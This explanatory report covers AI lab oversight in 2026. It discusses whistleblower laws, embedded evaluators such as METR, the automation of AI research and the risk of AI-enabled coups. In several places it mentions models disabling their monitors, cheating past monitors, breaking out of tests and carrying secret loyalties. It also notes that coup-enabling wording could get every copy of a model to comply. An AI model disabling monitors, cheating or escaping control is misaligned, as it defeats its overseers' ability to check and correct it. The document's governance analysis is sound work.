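An employee whose managers ignore internal procedures may want to go to a public authority. Whether the law protects her depends on her job, what she knows and whom she tells. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. In the European Union, a 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan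 support, but Congress has not passed it.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
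| EU directive, for the AI Act | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors and others who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer's own channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases |
| US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress, or a superior |

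California's law protects only a small part of a lab's staff. A tester who finds that a model has been disabling its monitor could report this to the attorney general if she reasonably believed that it posed a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. If her employer then dismissed her, it would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A product engineer who noticed the same behaviour probably couldn't use this protection, because managing such risks isn't his job. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the authorities, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

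Jacob Coxon's resignation shows how little of the year's dissent the law would have covered. SB 53 probably would not have protected him, because of the job he held, because he spoke to the public and because his criticism was general. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns gave him more protection, but that promise is a company policy that the board can change.

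SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and pass reports to their directors at least every quarter. This addresses the common complaint that reports disappear. It does less to improve the quality of the answer, because a company could send a monthly message saying that its investigation is continuing.

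European law lets a much broader range of people report and covers some disclosures to the public. For example, an employee can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But the report has to concern a breach of the AI Act, and the protection is most useful to people employed in Europe. An Irish company is the EU provider of OpenAI's models, but that would be of limited help to a researcher who lost her job in San Francisco.

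Since 2016, US federal law has let Americans disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This is a good compromise, because the official learns the secret and competitors don't. But this protection doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal. The official also needs enough technical knowledge to tell a serious warning from a misunderstanding.

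Strong legal protection has drawbacks. An employee who expects to be fired for good reason could file a safety complaint first, and managers might then hesitate to dismiss her. A company might also assign fewer people to safety-critical work if that work came with special rights. These problems seem smaller than the one that legal protection solves. In a case like the October dismissals at OpenAI, a court could at least examine evidence that outsiders can't see, and both sides would have to support their claims.

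Employees' reports could also reach the public faster if companies had to publish serious incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company had no formal policy for publishing them and that he wanted one (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In the same article, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

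### Evaluators inside the lab

An outsider who works inside the company can learn things without waiting for an employee to take a risk. Outside testers used to examine a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), pointed out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose earlier in development. Testing at that stage also reveals little about a company's practices, for example whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo tests models for deception and wants to do this embedded work, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the attack does support it.

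In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

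Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are looser on this point. They exclude organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and warn against teams whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Accenture is too large to depend on any one AI company. But the partners who run a joint business may still dislike a report that embarrasses their client, much as Boeing's appointed inspectors had to think about who decided their promotions.

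Confidentiality was harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October both labs were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after promising them editorial independence. The labs feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only the ability to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

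Both precautions would protect secrets but weaken the evaluation somewhat. An engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator that her team skipped a test if a manager is in the room. And an evaluator who has seen only one lab can't tell whether its carelessness is unusual.

Redactions cause trouble because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. An evaluator might discover that an unusual training method causes a monitor to miss 30 per cent of a model's attempts to cheat. The company could reasonably ask her to leave out the method, because publishing it would help competitors, but it would have no good reason to remove the 30 per cent figure. A contract like one that Reuters saw, which forbids publishing anything confidential without the company's consent, could let it remove both.

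Anthropic's agreement with METR is the best example so far of rules that let a lab hear dissent, keep secrets and still decide. Abdullahi (2026) reported the agreement in mid-October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the cuts.

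Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. OpenAI and its former employee Tomek Korbak now dispute what an employee may tell METR, and guidance like Anthropic's clears up that sort of question. Clear permission is easy for a lab to give and protects both sides, since honest employees know what they can share and the company can still act against anyone who shares more.

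METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's consent to publish. Trusting a new evaluator with less at first makes some sense, but Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason to be agreeable.

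OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work includes studying what happens inside models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the voluntary accord that it and five other companies signed at the White House in September. This is a first phase, so OpenAI may still grant more access.

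Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison gives Anthropic some reason to worry. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they worked in, and that its staff were afraid to contradict their own superiors. Embedded evaluators can likewise come to share a lab's assumptions after months of working alongside its researchers. Rotating them would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the lab works and would be one more person who knew its secrets.

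Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Lack of influence is the hardest of these to fix by contract. If METR publishes a damning report about Anthropic, the company's executives can still carry on as before. Publication might frighten customers, investors or staff into demanding a change, but this is slower than a veto and works only if they can understand the report.

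On 30 November, Amodei proposed laws that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of AI systems when they judge the risk unacceptable, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The laws would also require embedded evaluators and independent testing. Only weeks before, critics had accused Anthropic of wanting something much weaker. According to Calvin, a draft bill the company had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a system.

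## What happens to staff influence when AI does more of the work?

Rules and outside evaluators restrain a lab's leaders, and so does the need for researchers to carry out their plans. Leaders may need fewer researchers as AI systems take over more of the research.

### Why leaders need their researchers

A chief executive who orders a training run needs staff to carry it out. Few people know how to train a frontier model, which is why the best are paid so much. Staff also know things their bosses don't, such as which safeguard has never worked properly. And they can threaten to leave, which is how OpenAI's employees defeated its directors in November 2023.

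Needing help from staff restrains leaders even when nobody protests. An executive who wants to hide a bad test result has to ask people to help, and any of them might refuse or tell someone. If the plan needs 50 people and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent. If it needs only three people, the chance is about 14 per cent.

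Researchers act as a check only on plans they dislike. The scientists at Los Alamos kept working on the bomb after Germany surrendered, and OpenAI's staff used their influence to bring back a chief executive the board had fired. So staff could lose some influence without every safety decision getting worse.

### What AI does inside the labs now

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 developed by the research group Epoch AI.

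| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | No AI involvement, or less than at AL3 | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | at least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved | none |

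Anthropic says that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of its AI R&D work. That figure includes the 26 per cent that Claude "leads", as Campbell (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In February, the "leads" share was less than 1 per cent. The term overstates Claude's independence, because a person still gives the instruction and supervises.

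The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent can spend a day producing something nobody uses, so this ratio doesn't mean that agents did three times as much useful work as people.

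Both companies measured themselves, using records that outsiders can't see. Anthropic drew on internal documents, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. This could bias the result in either direction, since a lab preparing to sell shares may want to look advanced to investors and restrained to regulators. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic could check its index.

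Researchers were very influential in 2026, even though AI was already doing this much of the work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, credits Jacob Coxon's resignation with driving that month's alarm about AI, only days before Anthropic published its index. Coxon's influence came from what he had seen and how many people listened to him. Anthropic couldn't stop him from being a credible witness, even though it could probably replace his work on pretraining fairly easily.

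Partial automation can also make the remaining people more important. The Decoder reported that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI did 90 per cent of a lab's research instantly and people did the other 10 per cent at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times faster, and those people could stop all of it. A few senior researchers might therefore gain influence for some time, even as most of their colleagues became easier to replace.

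Junior researchers seem likely to lose influence first. In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told a reporter that he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern for most tasks. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, which quotes him, predicted that human internships at OpenAI would be scarce.

### How staff could lose their influence

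Anything beyond this stage is a forecast. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Labs also discuss recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point and that it is not inevitable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely.

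Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, from tools that speed up programming to systems that run whole research projects. A professor predicted that people would eventually become the bottleneck and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". A former frontier lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might one day be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If he is right, a lab with a limited budget would rather buy chips than hire people, and researchers' scarce skills would no longer give them much bargaining power. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the labs. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers recruited some of them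 because they had already written about the subject, so the results don't show what the whole field thinks.

Researchers could lose their special knowledge before they lose their jobs. An engineer who runs an experiment herself may notice something strange she wasn't looking for. If 50 agents run it and another one summarises the results, she sees only what the summary includes, and the chief executive can read the same summary. Anthropic already has about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week, and other automated checks pass about 50 of the most serious to people.

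Automation might instead improve people's understanding. Higher-level programming languages let programmers write more complex software without following every operation of the machine, and AI tools might do something similar for people who oversee research. Agents also leave detailed logs, whereas people may forget what they did. How much staff benefit depends on whether they can read the logs and choose which questions to ask about them.

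The threat to leave would also weaken. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers resign. If people do all the research, the lab loses about 30 per cent of it. If agents do 90 per cent and can carry on without the people who left, the lab loses 3 per cent. But if the agents relied on those 300 people to set their tasks and check their results, the loss could again be close to 30 per cent. Leaders would therefore still depend on researchers unless AI replaced their supervision as well as their labour, and Anthropic's index shows no work at that level yet.

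### Could a few people seize power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought take this reasoning much further, arguing that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. The AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with how people stage coups without AI. They need soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running and many others to go along. Even a dictator depends on these people, and a coup can fail if too many refuse. If AI systems loyal to a few leaders could do their jobs, those leaders would need fewer people to comply.

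The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, sell them to the army and activate the loyalty later. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to gain power gradually.

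Automating research matters most for secret loyalties. At present, an executive who wanted to hide one in a frontier model would probably need help from several engineers, and others might notice the strange training data. If agents wrote the code, prepared the data and reviewed the result, one person with enough access might do it alone. The chance of exposure, 92 per cent in the 50-person plot, would then fall to almost nothing unless someone outside the plot was checking.

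The argument holds only if AI becomes good enough to replace people in the jobs that keep a government in power, and does what its controllers want. A small group must also be able to get control of it before others have anything comparable, without anyone finding out in time to stop them. The agents that broke out of tests in 2026 are evidence that companies can't yet count on their systems to obey them.

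Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards for AI labs and governments. Labs should train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties. Labs should also share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, oversee labs more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

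A model that refuses illegal orders could replace part of the check that employees now provide. But unlike employees, who have different consciences, copies of the same model will probably all refuse or all comply, so an executive who finds wording that gets one copy to comply can probably use it on the rest.

One objection is that a lab's chief executive could not hold a capital city with software alone. He or she would still need weapons, electricity and a steady supply of chips, all of which other people control. Davidson and his co-authors can reply that armies may buy autonomous weapons, which AI with a secret loyalty could then use. But those purchases would probably take years, and each one would give inspectors another chance to find the secret loyalty.

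Other powerful people might also intervene. One frontier lab researcher told Field, Douglas and Krueger that if a lab tried to keep such a system to itself, the American government would step in and "the FBI would raid them". Competing labs with similar models could help to detect or resist a plot. These checks are less reassuring if the person seizing power already runs the government or has its support.

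A plotter would also have to trust his AI. If he is hiding the plan from his staff, he can't ask them to check whether the system is deceiving him. That might make a cautious leader give up, but a reckless one might go ahead and hand power to a system that nobody controls, which could be even worse than a successful coup.

The proposed safeguards also have drawbacks. Sharing the strongest models with more groups makes it harder for a few people to monopolise them, but easier for someone to steal or misuse them. A lab might reasonably let several bodies inspect a model that can design viruses without letting all of them use it freely.

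The full scenario, a coup that relies on robots, remains speculative because so many things would have to go right for the plotters. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that a leader who needs fewer people faces fewer possible refusals. That claim also applies to ordinary misconduct, such as hiding a failed safety test from the board.

### Faster decisions by fewer people

A smaller group could also make better decisions. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, described by The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans keep control of the direction. A lab of that size would have fewer layers of management to filter out bad news. In the earlier example, three managers each knew only some of the seven reasons to delay a release. An AI system that had read every test log could have shown all seven reasons to each of them. A small group could also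 apply one standard to every model and withdraw a dangerous one in an afternoon.

The group would lose independent judgement. If ten people read a summary from one AI system, they may all miss whatever it left out. The chief executive would probably have chosen most of the ten, too. A lab could ask another company's model to summarise the same logs, but that would let a competitor's system read its secrets. A safer but slower option would be to have a few people read a random sample of the original logs before they see any summary.

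Speed would help most when the group needs to stop something. But if the same five people can release a model just as quickly, they have less time to hear from anyone who knows more than they do.

### When the strongest models stay inside

Field, Douglas and Krueger also asked whether labs would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or the government, or that labs would sell weaker versions. In 12 interviews, people said a release would help competitors, and in ten they said serving customers would use up computing power a lab could spend on its own research. But in ten interviews, people also mentioned the pressure to earn money and satisfy investors, which pushes labs towards release.

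By November 2026 the labs were restricting some of their strongest models but still selling them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, a Russian report that draws on CNBC, says that Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5.2 widely but offered Mythos 5.2, the same model without Fable's limits on cybersecurity and biology, only to selected companies. So some outsiders can still find faults in these models.

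Keeping the best models internal would also make it harder for unhappy staff to start a rival. If 100 people with good AI can do the work of 10,000, a few dozen former employees could build a serious competitor if they could buy access to a model as good as their old lab's. Without that access, they might stay far behind the lab however talented they were. That would avoid adding another lab to the race, but it would also weaken employees' threats to leave. Unless the lab admitted outside evaluators, its remaining employees would be the only people able to report a fault in the model, and there might be very few of them.
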